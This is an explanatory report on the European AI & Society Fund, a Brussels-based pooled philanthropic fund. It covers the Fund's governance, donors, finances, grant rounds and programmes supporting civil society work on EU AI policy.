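# The European AI and Society Fund: pooled philanthropy for civil society work on AI policy

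## What is the Fund, who runs it and what does it want?

The European AI & Society Fund is a philanthropic fund in Brussels that gives grants to civil society organisations working on artificial intelligence policy in Europe. These organisations are non-profit groups independent of government and business, and grantees have ranged from digital rights campaigners to patients' associations and sex workers' groups. Foundations provide the money, and a staff of six distributes it and organises training and meetings for grantees. Seven foundations started the Fund in September 2020. By March 2026 it had 18 partners, according to *State of Play* (2026), an update from the Network of European Foundations (NEF), the association that hosts the Fund. Almost all public information about the Fund comes from the Fund itself, NEF or the foundations that pay for it.

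The grantees have spent much of their time on the EU AI Act. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, the European Parliament and the member states reached a political agreement on it in December 2023, and it entered into force in August 2024. The Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a handful, such as social scoring (rating people on their behaviour or character and treating them worse for a low score), and puts duties on those who build or use "high-risk" systems, for instance in hiring or policing. Some of the bans are only partial. In its *Annual report 2023*, the Fund described the December 2023 agreement as "at least partially" prohibiting uses such as remote biometric recognition and predictive policing.

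The rules also apply in stages. The bans took effect in February 2025, and the 2024 text set August 2026 for most of the rest and August 2027 for some high-risk duties. Much of the practical detail was still undecided when the law passed. When the Fund presented *Strategic actions for philanthropy and civil society*, a report it had commissioned, it told other funders to expect two years of decisions about how the Act would work. In late 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would rewrite parts of the Act and of the EU's data protection law, and the Fund began briefing funders on how to help civil society resist it.

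### Why foundations pool their money

A pooled fund collects money from several foundations and makes grants under one strategy. A foundation supporting work on AI in a dozen European countries by itself would need specialist staff, contacts in each country and a way to choose among applicants. In a pooled fund, it shares the cost of one team that has all of these, and has a say in strategy alongside the other contributors.

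The Limelight Foundation, a Dutch funder, joined the European AI & Society Fund in 2022. It wrote in the Fund's *Annual Report December 2021 – December 2022* that joining forces with others had helped it bring in people whom AI directly harms, which it lacked the capacity to do alone. It had also learned from the Fund's team and the other foundations. The Fund argues on its *About us* page that a pool also lowers the risk to any single funder and makes the field's funding more resilient. NEF argues more broadly that governments around the world are cutting their funding and leaving a gap too big for one foundation to fill.

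These sources have a stake in what they describe. The Fund goes further on its home page, *Shaping AI to better serve society*, and promises an impact "no individual funder can achieve alone". That is doubtful as far as money is concerned, because the Ford Foundation, one of the 18, could cover the Fund's 2026 budget of €3.5 million many times over. Limelight's point about staff and knowledge is more convincing, at least for smaller foundations.

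Pooling also adds overhead, since part of each contribution pays for the intermediary's staff and the host's fee. In the guidance for its 2026 programme *Building Narrative Power*, the Fund says it gives no direct grants to other pooled funds and urges its donors to support them directly, to avoid "multiple layers of overhead costs".

### How it began

According to Mozilla's *Launching the European AI Fund*, a blog post from launch week, the idea dates from 2019, when a group of funders met at Mozilla's Berlin office to discuss how they could together influence the direction of AI in Europe. Over several months of discussions involving dozens of organisations, they arrived at a joint fund. The fund was announced publicly on 24 September 2020, the date on Philea's *European AI Fund is launched by consortium of foundations working in Europe* (2020). The seven founders were the Charles Stewart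 Mott Foundation and the Open Society Foundations, both American; the King Baudouin Foundation from Belgium; Stiftung Mercator from Germany; the Oak Foundation from Switzerland; Luminate, the philanthropic organisation of the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar; and Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser.

They argued that the Commission and national governments would spend the next five years planning Europe's digital transformation, and that civil society was too weak to participate properly. "In the debate over AI rules, the voice of civil society often gets lost," the first co-chairs said in the European AI Fund's launch statement. They wanted consumer groups, racial and economic justice organisations and trade unions to have their own AI expertise. Joost Mönks, who lectured on philanthropy at the University of Geneva, was not involved in the launch but agreed. He told the philanthropy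 magazine Alliance that both civil society and philanthropy had been "largely absent" from debates on digital transformation.

The European AI Fund's *Annual Report August 2020 – August 2021* explains the founders' reasoning. Large companies such as Amazon and Google held most of the deep technical knowledge of AI, and most research on AI's social effects drew on American cases. But Europe had shown with its data protection law that it could set norms for the rest of the world, so a fairly small sum spent on European advocacy might have a far-reaching effect. The founders committed to this approach about seven months before the Commission published its proposal for the AI Act.

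The organisation was first called the European AI Fund, a name that could also have described a venture capital firm. It took its present name in early 2023, officially to reflect its mission better. Its *Strategy 2023-2025* (2022) gives a blunter reason among the lessons from its first two years: "people can't immediately grasp who we are and what we do".

### Who decides

The Fund operates inside NEF, which turns fifty in 2027 and had eight such joint programmes in March 2026, including Civitates, a fund for democracy, and EPIM, a fund for work on migration. NEF provides the legal, financial and administrative structure, and its rules also apply to grantees. Applicants who reach the second round must submit registration papers and accounts and answer a questionnaire about how they run their organisation. A grantee that wants to pass more than €30,000 to a partner without audited accounts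 must put a financial controller in place.

NEF, which hosts the Fund, provides little outside check on the foundations behind the Fund, because people from largely the same foundations oversee both. In August 2026, NEF's *Our Leadership & Staff* listed eight board members, seven of whom held senior posts at foundations that are also partners in the Fund: Fondation de France, Mott, King Baudouin, Robert Bosch, Compagnia di San Paolo, Adessium and Oak. This overlap is unsurprising, since NEF is an association of foundations.

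The Steering Committee sets the Fund's direction, and every partner foundation has a seat on it. In May 2022 the committee agreed to support the Fund for at least three more years. That October it discussed the next strategy and approved a round of grants, and in December 2025 it adopted the strategy now in force. Partners also help select grantees. In the mid-term update to its *Strategy 2023-2025* (2024), the Fund wrote that it puts grantees "in the driving seat" and is aware of the imbalance of power between those who give money and those who ask for it. But the foundations that finance the Fund vote on its strategy, while grantees have no seat on the committee and influence the Fund through surveys, feedback and annual meetings.

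Two elected co-chairs lead the committee. Mark Surman, executive director of the Mozilla Foundation, and Swee Leng Harris, a principal at Luminate, took the posts at the launch for a planned two years. Becky Hogge of the Open Society Foundations later became a co-chair and stood down in May 2022. Carla Hustedt of Stiftung Mercator was elected that October and served alongside Surman. By the 2023 annual report, Guillermo Beltrà had replaced Surman.

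Hustedt and Beltrà are still the co-chairs. The Fund's *Our team* page named them in January 2026, and in March 2026 NEF listed their employers, Mercator and Luminate, as co-chairs. Hustedt directs Mercator's Centre for Digital Society and previously headed a project on the ethics of algorithms at the Bertelsmann Foundation. Beltrà was leading the Open Society Foundations' technology team for Europe and Central Asia when he became co-chair. He had moved to Luminate by June 2024 and is now policy director at Luminate Strategic Initiatives. Earlier in his career he led the global policy team at Access Now, a digital rights group that was among the Fund's first grantees.

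The staff, two people in 2021, handle the day-to-day work. Frederike Kaltheuner ran the Fund first, as interim manager at its launch and then as director from early 2021 (the first annual report gives both January and February). Catherine Miller became director in 2022. She had been a BBC journalist, then director of policy and later chief executive of Doteveryone, a British think tank on responsible technology.

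The Fund split the top job when its 2026 strategy began. Evelyne Paradis, who had spent 14 years as executive director of the LGBTI organisation ILGA-Europe, joined Miller as co-director. The Fund's *Vacancy* notice had asked for experience of leading teams and of grantmaking or philanthropy, but did not require expertise in technology. Both directors report to the Steering Committee and share responsibility for strategy, while the new post concentrates on delivery. Miller said in *Introducing our new Co-Director* that the arrangement would help the Fund "scale and sustain" its work. Both were in post in August 2026, along with four colleagues who handle partnerships, grantmaking, community work and grants administration.

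### What it has wanted since 2020

The Fund has set out its aims three times, at its launch and in two formal strategies. It announced the latest, *Strategy 2026-2030*, in January 2026. It had originally planned for this strategy to end in 2028.

| | 2020 launch | 2023–2025 | 2026–2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall aim | A varied set of European civil society groups working on policy and technology | Civil society as "an active and effective participant" in AI policy | To "reclaim the direction of AI so that it serves people, society and planet" |
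| For civil society | Build up groups that already work on AI and bring in others whose field it affects | More groups, and more kinds of group, with the skills to change policy | A community with the collective power to redirect AI |
| For funders | No separate aim in the launch statement | More foundations, and more kinds of foundation, supporting the work | More money from a wider range of funders, free of corporate ties |
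| For the Fund itself | Give money and organisational support | To be "a valuable participant" in the field | Get funders and grantees to work to a common strategy |

The first two columns both describe a debate from which some people are missing and a funder that helps them join it. In the strategy written in 2022, even the vision was about civil society. It would have been achieved if the groups had become effective participants, whatever AI turned out to be like. The Fund's measures of success were also about the groups, such as whether grantees reported better policy skills, appeared more often in the media or got their recommendations adopted.

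The Fund broke with its earlier aims in June 2024, when it updated that strategy midway through. Its new vision was "Artificial Intelligence that serves people and society, now and into the future", which made civil society a means rather than the goal. The Fund now wanted a public interest community that "drives the agenda", and it claimed "a leadership role" among funders, having earlier hoped to be a valuable participant. It attributed the change to the arrival of ChatGPT, which had made politicians more willing to act but had also strengthened a few large companies. It also planned four new grant programmes, on enforcing regulation, global governance, political ideas and public narratives.

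After that, the Fund's language hardened. In *Turning the tide on AI*, its agenda for 2025, it said Donald Trump's election showed that "the US model of AI is rotten" and called on Europe to build an alternative. In its 2026 strategy, it wrote of breaking "the stranglehold of tech corporations". NEF describes the Fund's move from "ecosystem enabler" to "strategic actor". The work is less dramatic than the wording suggests. The Fund backs groups that try to shape public debate, propose policy or hold companies and governments to account, and most of that work would have fit its earlier strategies.

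The Fund was also worried about corporate power in its first annual report, where it listed monopoly last of five dangers, after state surveillance, the manipulation of democracy, discriminatory automated decisions and commercial profiling. By 2024 it was presenting the concentration of control over AI as a cause of the other harms, one that worsens inequality, infringes rights and undermines democracy.

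The Fund has also changed how long it intends to support its grantees. In 2022 it meant its grants to help groups get started. It planned "off-ramps" to other sources of money, hoped to help at least half of the groups find follow-on funding, and promised not to open new programmes without working out how they would survive afterwards. It admitted that this plan was weak because not many European foundations had yet acted on their interest in AI. In its 2024 update, the Fund spoke of sustaining the community it had built, and its current strategy offers "ongoing, flexible funding". This is better for a small group that wants to keep an AI specialist on the payroll, though it also leaves the group dependent on the Fund for longer.

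The newer themes are climate, labour and what the Fund calls the social fabric. As of March 2026, staff were still exploring these through interviews and desk research to find out where grants would be most useful. All three have some history at the Fund. Friends of the Earth Europe was in the first group of grantees, the founders named trade unions in their launch statement, and the 2022 strategy listed damage to democracy and to climate action among AI's possible harms. The Fund deliberately avoids a technical definition of AI so that it can also pay for work on the buildings and supply chains behind the software, which helps it take on these themes.

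NEF reported that by mid-2026 the Fund was concentrating on helping grantees who work on accountability adapt to a changed political climate, and on countering the technology industry's influence over how people talk about AI. The Building Narrative Power programme, which opened in July, covers data centres, jobs and young people's lives. These subjects overlap considerably with the three themes, but the Fund says it chose them because opinion research suggests they are what the public cares about most.

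The Fund's public wording has softened a little. An earlier version of its *About Us* page began with a few powerful corporations that "have captured the direction of Artificial Intelligence". The current version begins with a promise "to make sure the public has a say", though further down it still refers to the "entrenched power of the tech giants".

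## Who pays for the Fund, and how much money does it handle?

Eighteen organisations pay into the Fund. Ten are European: Adessium, Limelight, Porticus and the Postcode Loterij (a lottery) from the Netherlands, Robert Bosch and Mercator from Germany, and King Baudouin, Oak, Fondation de France and Italy's Compagnia di San Paolo. Seven are American: Ford, Hewlett, MacArthur, Mott, Mozilla, Open Society and AI Collaborative. The remaining partner is Luminate. Pierre Omidyar's fortune funds both Luminate and AI Collaborative, which is part of his philanthropic group.

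### Who has joined and who has left

| Period | Joined | Left | Partners at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | King Baudouin, Luminate, Mercator, Mott, Mozilla, Oak, Open Society | | 7 |
| To end of 2022 | Bertelsmann, Bosch, Ford, Limelight, Fondation Nicolas Puech, Porticus | | 13 |
| 2023 | Adessium, MacArthur | Bertelsmann, Isocrates (formerly Fondation Nicolas Puech) | 13 |
| 2024 | AI Collaborative, Compagnia di San Paolo, Fondation de France, Hewlett | | 17 |
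| Early 2026 | Postcode Loterij | | 18 |

All seven founders are still partners. Bosch, Ford and Fondation Nicolas Puech were partners when the King Baudouin Foundation publicised the first 16 grants, which began in April 2021. MacArthur joined in 2023, having funded very little in Europe before.

Only two partners have ever left the Fund. Bertelsmann changed its strategy, and Isocrates wound down its activities and stopped making new grants. All the other partners had renewed or increased their commitments by June 2024, according to the Fund's *Mid-term Strategy Update June 2024* (2024). This suggests they are satisfied, since partners see the Fund's work from the inside. The Fund sometimes counts 20 funders since 2020 and sometimes 18 partners because of the two departures.

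### Income and spending

The Fund's annual reports for 2022 and 2023 break down its income and spending. In the table, grants include the small sums that grantees can request for training.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Carried in from the previous year | €1.99m | €2.17m |
| New money from partners | €2.63m | €1.85m |
| Spent | €2.46m | €2.35m |
| of which grants | €2.13m (86%) | €1.86m (79%) |
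| of which events, research and communications | €0.07m (3%) | €0.16m (7%) |
| of which staff and coordination | €0.27m (11%) | €0.32m (14%) |
| Left at the end of the year | €2.17m | €1.67m |

The Fund's large balances include money already promised to grantees. In November 2022 it promised €1.9 million to 14 organisations over two years, and much of what it held that December was committed to those grants.

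Overheads were a bigger share of spending in 2023, partly because the Fund hired a third member of staff and partly because grantees were slow to ask for their instalments. The Fund had budgeted €2.65 million for grants that year and paid out €1.86 million. If it had paid the full amount, staff and coordination would have made up about 10% of spending. NEF's fee for hosting the Fund was €40,000 in each year, under 2% of the total. These proportions may have changed, because the staff has since doubled.

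In the text of its 2023 report, the Fund thanked partners for "over €2m", but the payments in the income table add up to €1.85 million. The Fund did not explain the difference, which might be money that partners had promised but not yet transferred.

A single year's income does not reliably show who supports the Fund, because partners pay on the dates in their agreements and one transfer may cover several years. Limelight, Luminate, Mercator, Mozilla and Porticus are missing from the 2023 income table, but none of these partners had withdrawn. They had supplied 42% of the new money the year before, and one of Mercator's directors was co-chairing the Steering Committee.

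The American foundations' own records show steadier giving than the Fund's accounts do. The Mott Foundation's *European AI Fund*, a grant listing, shows $250,000 for the thirty months to December 2022, or $100,000 a year. Mott then gave another $250,000 for 2023 and 2024, and $400,000 for 2025 to 2027, or about $133,000 a year. The Fund's accounts show €44,000 from Mott in 2022 and €113,000 in 2023, which could wrongly suggest that Mott had more than doubled its support.

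The Ford Foundation's annual support has fallen from $175,000 to $150,000, although its current grant is larger in total. Ford gave $350,000 for two years from March 2023, including $100,000 that it added in August 2024. Its current grant is $450,000 over three years, ending in May 2028.

### Fundraising since 2024

In its early years, the Fund awarded and raised less than it had planned. According to Mott's first listing, it aimed to award more than $5.8 million in grants by the end of 2022. By then it had awarded almost €4.3 million, worth less than $5 million at the time. Its income target for 2023 to 2025 was €2.675 million a year, and it missed the 2023 target by about €800,000.

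The Fund became more ambitious in mid-2024, when it asked funders for at least €10 million in additional money within 18 months. Its appeal, *Launching our new Build & Breakthrough initiatives to meet the AI challenge*, reported that it already had pledges of over €4 million. Luminate promised $1 million later that year. By the end of 2024 the Fund had secured more than €5 million, according to *Our impact in 2024*. In early 2026, *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI* announced that the Fund had reached its target.

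That €10 million can't be compared with a year's income in the accounts. The title refers to pledges, though the text below it refers to the Fund bringing the money in, and some current grants run until 2027 or 2028. The original target also covered "aligned grantmaking", money that foundations give directly to civil society groups in line with the Fund's strategy. The Fund did not say in 2026 whether the €10 million included any such money. Its 2026 budget of €3.5 million is a better measure of its size, and makes it only somewhat larger than in 2022.

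In early 2026, the European AI & Society Fund announced €1 million from its newest partner, the Postcode Loterij. This is more than any partner contributed in 2022 or 2023, but the Fund did not state how many years the award covers.

The Fund has published two different totals for its grants since 2020. In January 2026 its *About Us* page listed over €14.5 million "distributed" to 70 organisations and 14 fellows. A later version lists €13.6 million "awarded". This is odd, because a running total should not fall and a funder has normally awarded more than it has paid out. The Fund explained neither figure.

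The lower total is consistent with the Fund's other records. Grants to the organisations it was supporting in 2023 add up to €5.6 million over their full terms. The Fund awarded €3.5 million in 2024 and, according to *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026*, distributed €2.4 million of new funding in 2025. It spent another €1.8 million on renewals for 14 groups at the start of 2026. These amounts total €13.3 million, and six grants made in 2021 for research on technology in the pandemic would account for most of the rest.

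### Who else pays for this work

The Fund's report *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe?* (2023) examines how the Fund's grantees financed themselves and which other foundations might help. It updated a 2021 study by Fieke Jansen, Julia Reinhardt and Susan Morgan. Staff surveyed the grantees in February 2023 and looked up public information on 32 potential funders. Reinhardt interviewed 11 European foundations outside the Fund, and someone at MacArthur described the situation in the United States.

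The Fund promised grantees that it would keep their answers confidential, even from its own partners, because grantees feared that talking openly about their finances would hurt their chances of getting grants.

Two-thirds of the grantees also received money directly from at least one of the Fund's partners. Grantees named 41 foundations that supported them, but they relied heavily on Open Society, Bosch and Luminate, especially for core funding. Some of these foundations were reviewing their strategies at the time, and several grantees were worried. Many said that without follow-on money they would have to sharply cut back or stop their AI work. Established health, environment and migration groups had steadier funding, though not necessarily for work on AI.

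Access to funding also depended on location. German groups had far more foundations to turn to than groups in Spain or Poland, which publish mostly in their own languages and found it hard to get noticed. EU money only partly solved the problem. One EU programme on rights and equality had a €16 million call open, with a minimum grant of €75,000, but some grantees did not apply because of the paperwork.

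Few of the foundations had a programme with AI in its name. Most funded democracy or human rights, and became interested in AI when one staff or board member pushed for it. At one foundation, a programme manager wanted to fund work on how AI spreads extremism among young migrants but did not expect to persuade the leadership. At another, a trustee had directed some money to two conferences, but the staff thought the field "too complicated" to go further.

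In the United States, many foundations had moved into technology around 2017 and again after the racial justice protests of 2020, but hardly any new ones had followed, and interest in AI bias was already fading. The Fund concluded that European philanthropy might also have a limit, in which case the Fund might have to reconsider supporting a wide range of groups.

This research was limited because many foundations never replied to the Fund, grantees reported their finances in whatever format they chose, and the survey left out groups without a grant. The Fund also had an interest in finding that the field needed more money. The finding about dependence is more credible than the rest because it is unflattering to the Fund's own partners.

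### Briefings for other foundations

The foundations that Reinhardt interviewed mostly wanted information and contacts, and several were wary of committing to a pooled fund. The Fund already offered online "learning lunches" that suited them, which it runs with Ariadne, a European network of funders. It held 12 between January 2023 and June 2024, on subjects from the basics of ChatGPT to predictive policing.

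By 2025 the Fund was holding quarterly briefings for funders, some with a written paper. Its publications index lists papers on digital sovereignty (how far Europe controls the technology it relies on), automated welfare systems, the Digital Omnibus and data centres. Grantees often give the presentations. At the welfare session the speakers came from Amnesty International's technology programme and from Civio, a Spanish newsroom that has gone to court over a government algorithm. Foundations learn about a subject and meet groups they could fund, but they hear mainly from one side of the argument.

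It is hard to tell how much new money the briefings have brought in. Fondation de France, an umbrella for more than 900 foundations, was interviewed in 2023 and joined the Fund a year later, but it was already planning to make digital transformation a priority. Eli Sugarman of the Hewlett Foundation said that taking part had helped Hewlett fit Europe into its own AI grantmaking, so the Fund is partly a source of advice for a large American foundation.

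### What dependence on a few donors means for grantees

Open Society provided between 22% and 23% of new money in both 2022 and 2023. American foundations together gave 37% in 2022 and 50% in 2023, or 42% over the two years, not counting Luminate. The Fund could probably survive losing any one of these foundations.

The Fund's grantees are more exposed, because a group that receives Open Society money both directly and through the Fund could lose both if Open Society changed its funding priorities. Pooling spreads risk for foundations, as the Fund argues, but much less for groups that already depend on the same foundations.

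Donors could also influence what grantees say. The Fund argues on *Our funding partners* that independent philanthropic money enables groups to speak up. Companies provide little of the grantees' income, and only one grantee reported accepting corporate donations in the 2023 survey. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, has said that its grant is "structured to maintain our independence", but this is weak evidence because the Fund published the remark when it renewed the institute's grant. The grantees' insistence on confidentiality in 2023 is stronger evidence, and suggests that they are careful about what they say to funders, at least about money. Unrestricted grants help protect independence because no donor has to approve each project, but a group still has to think about its next renewal.

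In the 2023 review, the Fund criticised foundations built on technology fortunes, writing that they tend to take more direction from their founder and to have fewer checks. Its example was the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from AI, which it described as largely financed by Elon Musk's foundation. The Fund complained that policymakers could mistake the institute's position for that of civil society as a whole.

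Some of the Fund's own money also comes from technology fortunes, including Omidyar's, though the review named Luminate and Limelight as exceptions that do work with older foundations. The Fund can reasonably reply that 18 partners share control and no founder can dictate its strategy. But it does not always make clear when a donor is also one of its overseers. *Luminate provides $1 million to grow our work*, which announced the donation, quoted Guillermo Beltrà on how well placed the Fund was to deliver. Beltrà was the Fund's co-chair, but the announcement gave only his title at Luminate.

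The Fund takes American money but still attacks American technology companies. The more likely danger is that large foundations will lose interest or find bigger projects. Fortune (2025) listed AI Collaborative, MacArthur and Ford among the main philanthropic backers of Current AI, a $400 million foundation for public interest AI that launched in France with support from technology companies. Their contributions to the Fund are small by comparison, and they could end them far more easily than a grantee could replace the money.

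## How does the Fund choose grantees, and what has it paid for?

The Fund finds most of its new grantees through open calls, usually in two stages. Applicants send a short outline, and the Fund invites a minority of them to write a full proposal. The European AI Fund set this pattern with its first call, which closed in November 2020.

The Fund kept the first stage of its application process simple, following recommendations from The Engine Room, a non-profit that had published a report on fairer funding for technology groups. It received 220 applications from 28 countries. The director and a representative of the donors screened them, and a committee of donors chose 32 applicants to submit full proposals. The committee then reviewed the proposals with five outside experts, including Seeta Peña Gangadharan of the London School of Economics and Julia Keseru, The Engine Room's executive director.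 The reviewers focused on whether each project would make the organisation better at policy work and advocacy, but they also considered how the grantees would fit together as a group.

Sixteen organisations received grants lasting 12 to 18 months. The Fund increased its budget for these grants from €1 million to €1.55 million because it considered the work urgent. It said the grants ranged from €50,000 to €150,000, but the largest on its list is €130,000, for AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that investigates automated decisions.

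Experts advised the donors, who chose the grantees. Both groups would have liked to discuss the applications with each other, and the Fund promised to involve experts earlier next time. According to the Fund, a committee from the partner foundations again assessed the applications in 2022, with input from five outside experts.

One of the 2020 experts, Nani Jansen Reventlow, later founded Systemic Justice, an organisation that helps communities go to court. Its €250,000 grant was the largest in the 2022 call. Overlaps between assessors and grantees are hard to avoid in a small field, which is a good reason to publish assessors' names, as the Fund did in 2020.

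The Fund also learned from the first call that an open call "does not guarantee a truly diverse group of applicants". Organisations in the United Kingdom, Belgium and Germany had sent 100 of the 220 applications, and the Fund listed nine of the 16 winners under Belgium. For the 2022 call, it held information sessions and offered nine smaller organisations a mentor to help with their full proposals. It received fewer applications, 143, but they came from 33 countries. The 14 winners were based in 11 countries, including Slovenia, Greece and Serbia, compared with five countries for the first 16. This comparison slightly exaggerates the change, because several of the Brussels winners were networks with members across Europe.

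### The rounds since 2020

| Round | Applicants | Grants | Money | Success rate | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open call, 2020 | 220 | 16 | €1.55m | 7% | Build up policy and advocacy work on AI |
| Tech and COVID-19, 2020 | By invitation | 6 | €0.26m | – | Research on technology used in the pandemic |
| Open call, 2022 | 143 | 14 | €1.9m | 10% | Policy work, audits, court cases and journalism |
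| Ecosystem grants, 2023 | 159 | 7 | €0.2m | 4% | Small projects by new grantees |
| Renewals, 2024 | Existing grantees | 21 | Over €2m | – | Continue work until December 2025 |
| AI Act Implementation, 2025 | – | 10 | €0.4m | – | Influence how the Act works in practice |
| AI Accountability, 2025 | 325 | 15 | €2m | 5% | Hold those who cause harm with AI responsible |
| Renewals for 2026–2027 | 24 existing grantees | 14 | €1.8m | 58% | Keep up established work on AI |
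| Building Narrative Power, 2026 | – | At most 15 | €2m | – | Change how people talk about AI |

In the four open calls with a known number of applicants, the Fund received 847 applications and made 52 grants, about one for every 16 applications. Applicants to the AI Accountability call asked for €46 million, 23 times the amount available, according to *How ready are social and tech justice organisations...?*, the Fund's analysis of the round.

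The Fund is right that good groups go without money, but the number of applications, which it takes as proof of huge demand, overstates that demand. A short outline takes little work to write, and the European AI & Society Fund's call for proposals, *AI Accountability Grants* (2024), did not require applicants to be technology experts. The Fund has also said that far too few funders in the field hold open calls, so each one attracts applicants who have nowhere else to apply. Even so, about 143 of the accountability proposals (44%), or more than nine for every grant, mentioned a legal framework, which was close to the Fund's main aim.

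The two-stage application process spares most unsuccessful applicants a lot of work. In 2020 and 2022, about half of those who reached the second stage received a grant.

In 2023, the Fund tried a quicker way to choose grantees. It surveyed civil society groups about what they needed, then offered Ecosystem grants of up to about €30,000 through a rolling call with three rounds of decisions. It received 159 applications and spent the whole €200,000 in the first round. The Fund had to give up the method, concluding that a rolling call is "not feasible, when everyone in the field critically needs funding".

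Groups that already have a grant are in a much stronger position. Of the 24 that asked for renewal for 2026 and 2027, the European AI & Society Fund renewed 14 and ended its support for the other ten. Six of the 14 belonged to the first group of 16 grantees, so they will have had the Fund's support for more than six years by the end of 2027. Two others started with small grants. The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe received €40,000, and The Good Lobby Italy shared €30,000 with another Italian group. The small grants therefore let the Fund try out new organisations cheaply, even though the rolling call failed.

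### Build grants

In mid-2024 the Fund divided its grantmaking into two initiatives. Build grants sustain an organisation's work on AI over several years, and Breakthrough grants pay for projects aimed at a particular opportunity.

The first open call showed the need for Build grants. Many grantees wanted to hire someone to work on AI, but a contract of 12 to 18 months made it hard to attract and keep good staff. The European Network Against Racism received €120,000 from April 2021 but did not get its project under way until September 2022, when it appointed a policy adviser. In 2022 the Fund added €560,000 to support all 16 grantees until April 2023, and in its next call it offered two years of funding from the start.

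The Fund argues that unrestricted money also lets grantees change course when politics changes. It says many of its grantees' advocacy campaigns and court cases took years of continuous work. The argument is a good one, but only eight of the 14 Build grantees renewed for 2026 and 2027 are eligible for unrestricted money.

### Making Regulation Work

The Breakthrough Initiative aims for €10 million of investment, according to the European AI & Society Fund's *Our initiatives*. Its main programme so far is Making Regulation Work, a €4 million commitment that the Fund announced in 2024 after commissioning two reports on enforcing the AI Act.

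*Making the AI Act work*, which the Fund published in 2023 before the law was final, advised funders to keep supporting the groups that had earned credibility during the negotiations, and to add people with technical, research and campaigning skills. For *Strategic actions for philanthropy and civil society*, in 2024, the Fund asked the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law to examine where civil society could still influence the Act. The Fund said advocates had two years to press for tight bans on identifying people remotely by their faces or bodies, and for narrow exemptions for national security and migration, while companies would use the same time to widen the loopholes.

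The Fund then opened two calls. AI Act Implementation grants were worth up to €60,000, and the ten awarded in February 2025 averaged €40,000. They paid for work such as strengthening national networks, checking that technical standards respect fundamental rights, and helping creative workers use the Act. AI Accountability grants ranged from €10,000 to €200,000, for projects that had to finish by December 2026. The 15 grantees work on subjects including workers' rights, damage from data centres, and the profiling of black and migrant communities. Together, the two rounds equal the Fund's €2.4 million of new funding for 2025.

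The 325 accountability proposals gave the Fund a picture of the field that was disappointing in some respects. Social justice organisations sent 74% of them, which the Fund welcomed as a sign that groups outside technology now see how AI affects their own work. But although the Fund wanted projects that would test the new laws, most applicants proposed softer measures, such as writing ethical frameworks or raising awareness. Most also focused on governments. Applicants were confident about identifying abuses by public authorities but much less sure how to challenge companies over systems such as generative AI. Only 7% wanted to tackle the dominance of the largest technology companies, although the Fund had expected many to do so.

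The Fund was unsure whether the laws were too new or whether the field lacked legal and technical expertise. Its own call probably contributed, because it had invited groups with no background in technology, and many of them proposed the campaigning and education they already knew how to do. The Fund had also encouraged social justice and technology groups to apply together, but most partnerships were between similar organisations. It later set up a "community of practice" in which grantees from different fields compare methods, and about 20 of them attended its first meeting in person.

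### Changing how people talk about AI

By late 2026 the Fund had opened calls for two of its four planned Breakthrough programmes, one on regulation and one on public narratives. The Fund's *Four programmes to shape AI* describes another, on global governance, which would build networks to press for human rights in international rules.

The programme on narratives grew out of research that the Fund supported in 2023. The consultancy Rootcause studied media coverage of AI and found that journalists quoted the technology industry more often than the rest of the top 20 organisations combined. Even articles about regulation tended to be written from the industry's point of view. Rootcause recommended that civil society develop its own vision instead of reacting to what companies said.

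Building Narrative Power offers up to €150,000 per project to test messages about data centres, jobs or young people on particular audiences. On data centres, the Fund's *New €2m Building Narrative Power funding and learning programme* asks for work that helps local people go beyond resisting the expansion and have a say in how it happens. On jobs, it cites a study in which 57% of the public were concerned about AI's effect on employment, and the Fund wants projects to turn this general anxiety into something people will act on.

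The Fund closed its call on 31 August 2026 and has not yet made any awards from it. It planned to invite about 25 applicants to the second stage. Decisions are due on 14 December, and the grants will start in February 2027. The Fund warns applicants not to count on an extension. It excludes organisations in the United Kingdom and the Western Balkans, where it has supported groups before. The exclusion of the Western Balkans is a little surprising, because in 2025 the Fund said it was pleased by the number of applications from the Balkans.

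### The fellowship on market power

The Fund gives most of its money to organisations, but in 2024 it also ran a fellowship for individual researchers and journalists. The Open Society Foundations supported the fellowship and the Institute of International Education, an American non-profit, administered it, according to the European AI & Society Fund's *Global Fellowship Program on AI & Market Power* (2024). Unlike the Fund's grants, it was open to people anywhere in the world. fundsforNGOs, a website that lists funding opportunities, gave the total budget as $500,000.

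In November 2024 the Fund chose eight teams with 14 members in total. Some studied how a few companies control the computing power behind AI, and others looked at industries these companies were moving into. Yung Au and Srujana Katt examined military uses of large AI models. Jim Thomas studied generative biology, the use of AI to design biological material, and asked which companies were likely to dominate it. A team of three investigative journalists worked on AI in energy markets, according to the Fund's *How our AI & Market Power Fellows are fighting back against tech oligarchy*.

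The Fund summarised the fellows' findings in *AI & Market Power*. Microsoft, Amazon and Google control the cloud computing that AI developers rent, dominate the distribution of AI models, and influence start-ups by investing in them. They often combine an investment with credit for their own cloud services, or sell a model and the computing to run it as a package. Both practices make it harder for customers to leave. The fellows also warned governments that money for "sovereign AI", meaning AI under national or European control, could strengthen the same three companies.

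The warning about sovereign AI is the most useful of these findings, because European governments are investing in it now and could attach conditions. The broader conclusion that power is concentrated is less surprising. The call was for research on the abuse of market power and ways to challenge it, so it was likely to attract people who already thought the problem was serious.

### Help other than grants

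When the Fund asked its first grantees what else they needed, they most often asked for contact with computer scientists and other AI experts. Newcomers wanted to learn about AI, while groups that knew the technology wanted to learn how to influence the EU. Since their needs differed so much, the Fund offered each grantee up to €5,000 to spend on training of its choice.

Only four grantees used the money in 2022, but 29 asked for it in 2025. The Fund attributes the record demand to a more hostile climate, in which some organisations have faced surveillance and office raids. By 2025 there were also more grantees, and they could use the money for more things, including wellbeing. About one request in five was for wellbeing at work.

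The Fund also runs courses. In 2023 it held sessions on the AI Act's final negotiations and on the technology industry's positions, and invited experts to explain the technical side of AI. Another 35 people took From Activist to Manager, a course on the problems of running a team. The Fund admits that some grantees may attend its events because they feel obliged to, a sensible concern given that it also decides whether to renew their grants.

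In 2025 the Fund added a €10,000 Collective Action Fund for grantees that want to respond to an issue together. Several used it to work on AI-powered biometric surveillance at Pride marches in Hungary. When the European Commission moved to loosen its technology laws, the Fund paid an independent legal academic to identify the provisions most worth defending. This analysis may have been more useful to a small group about to meet officials than another few thousand euros.

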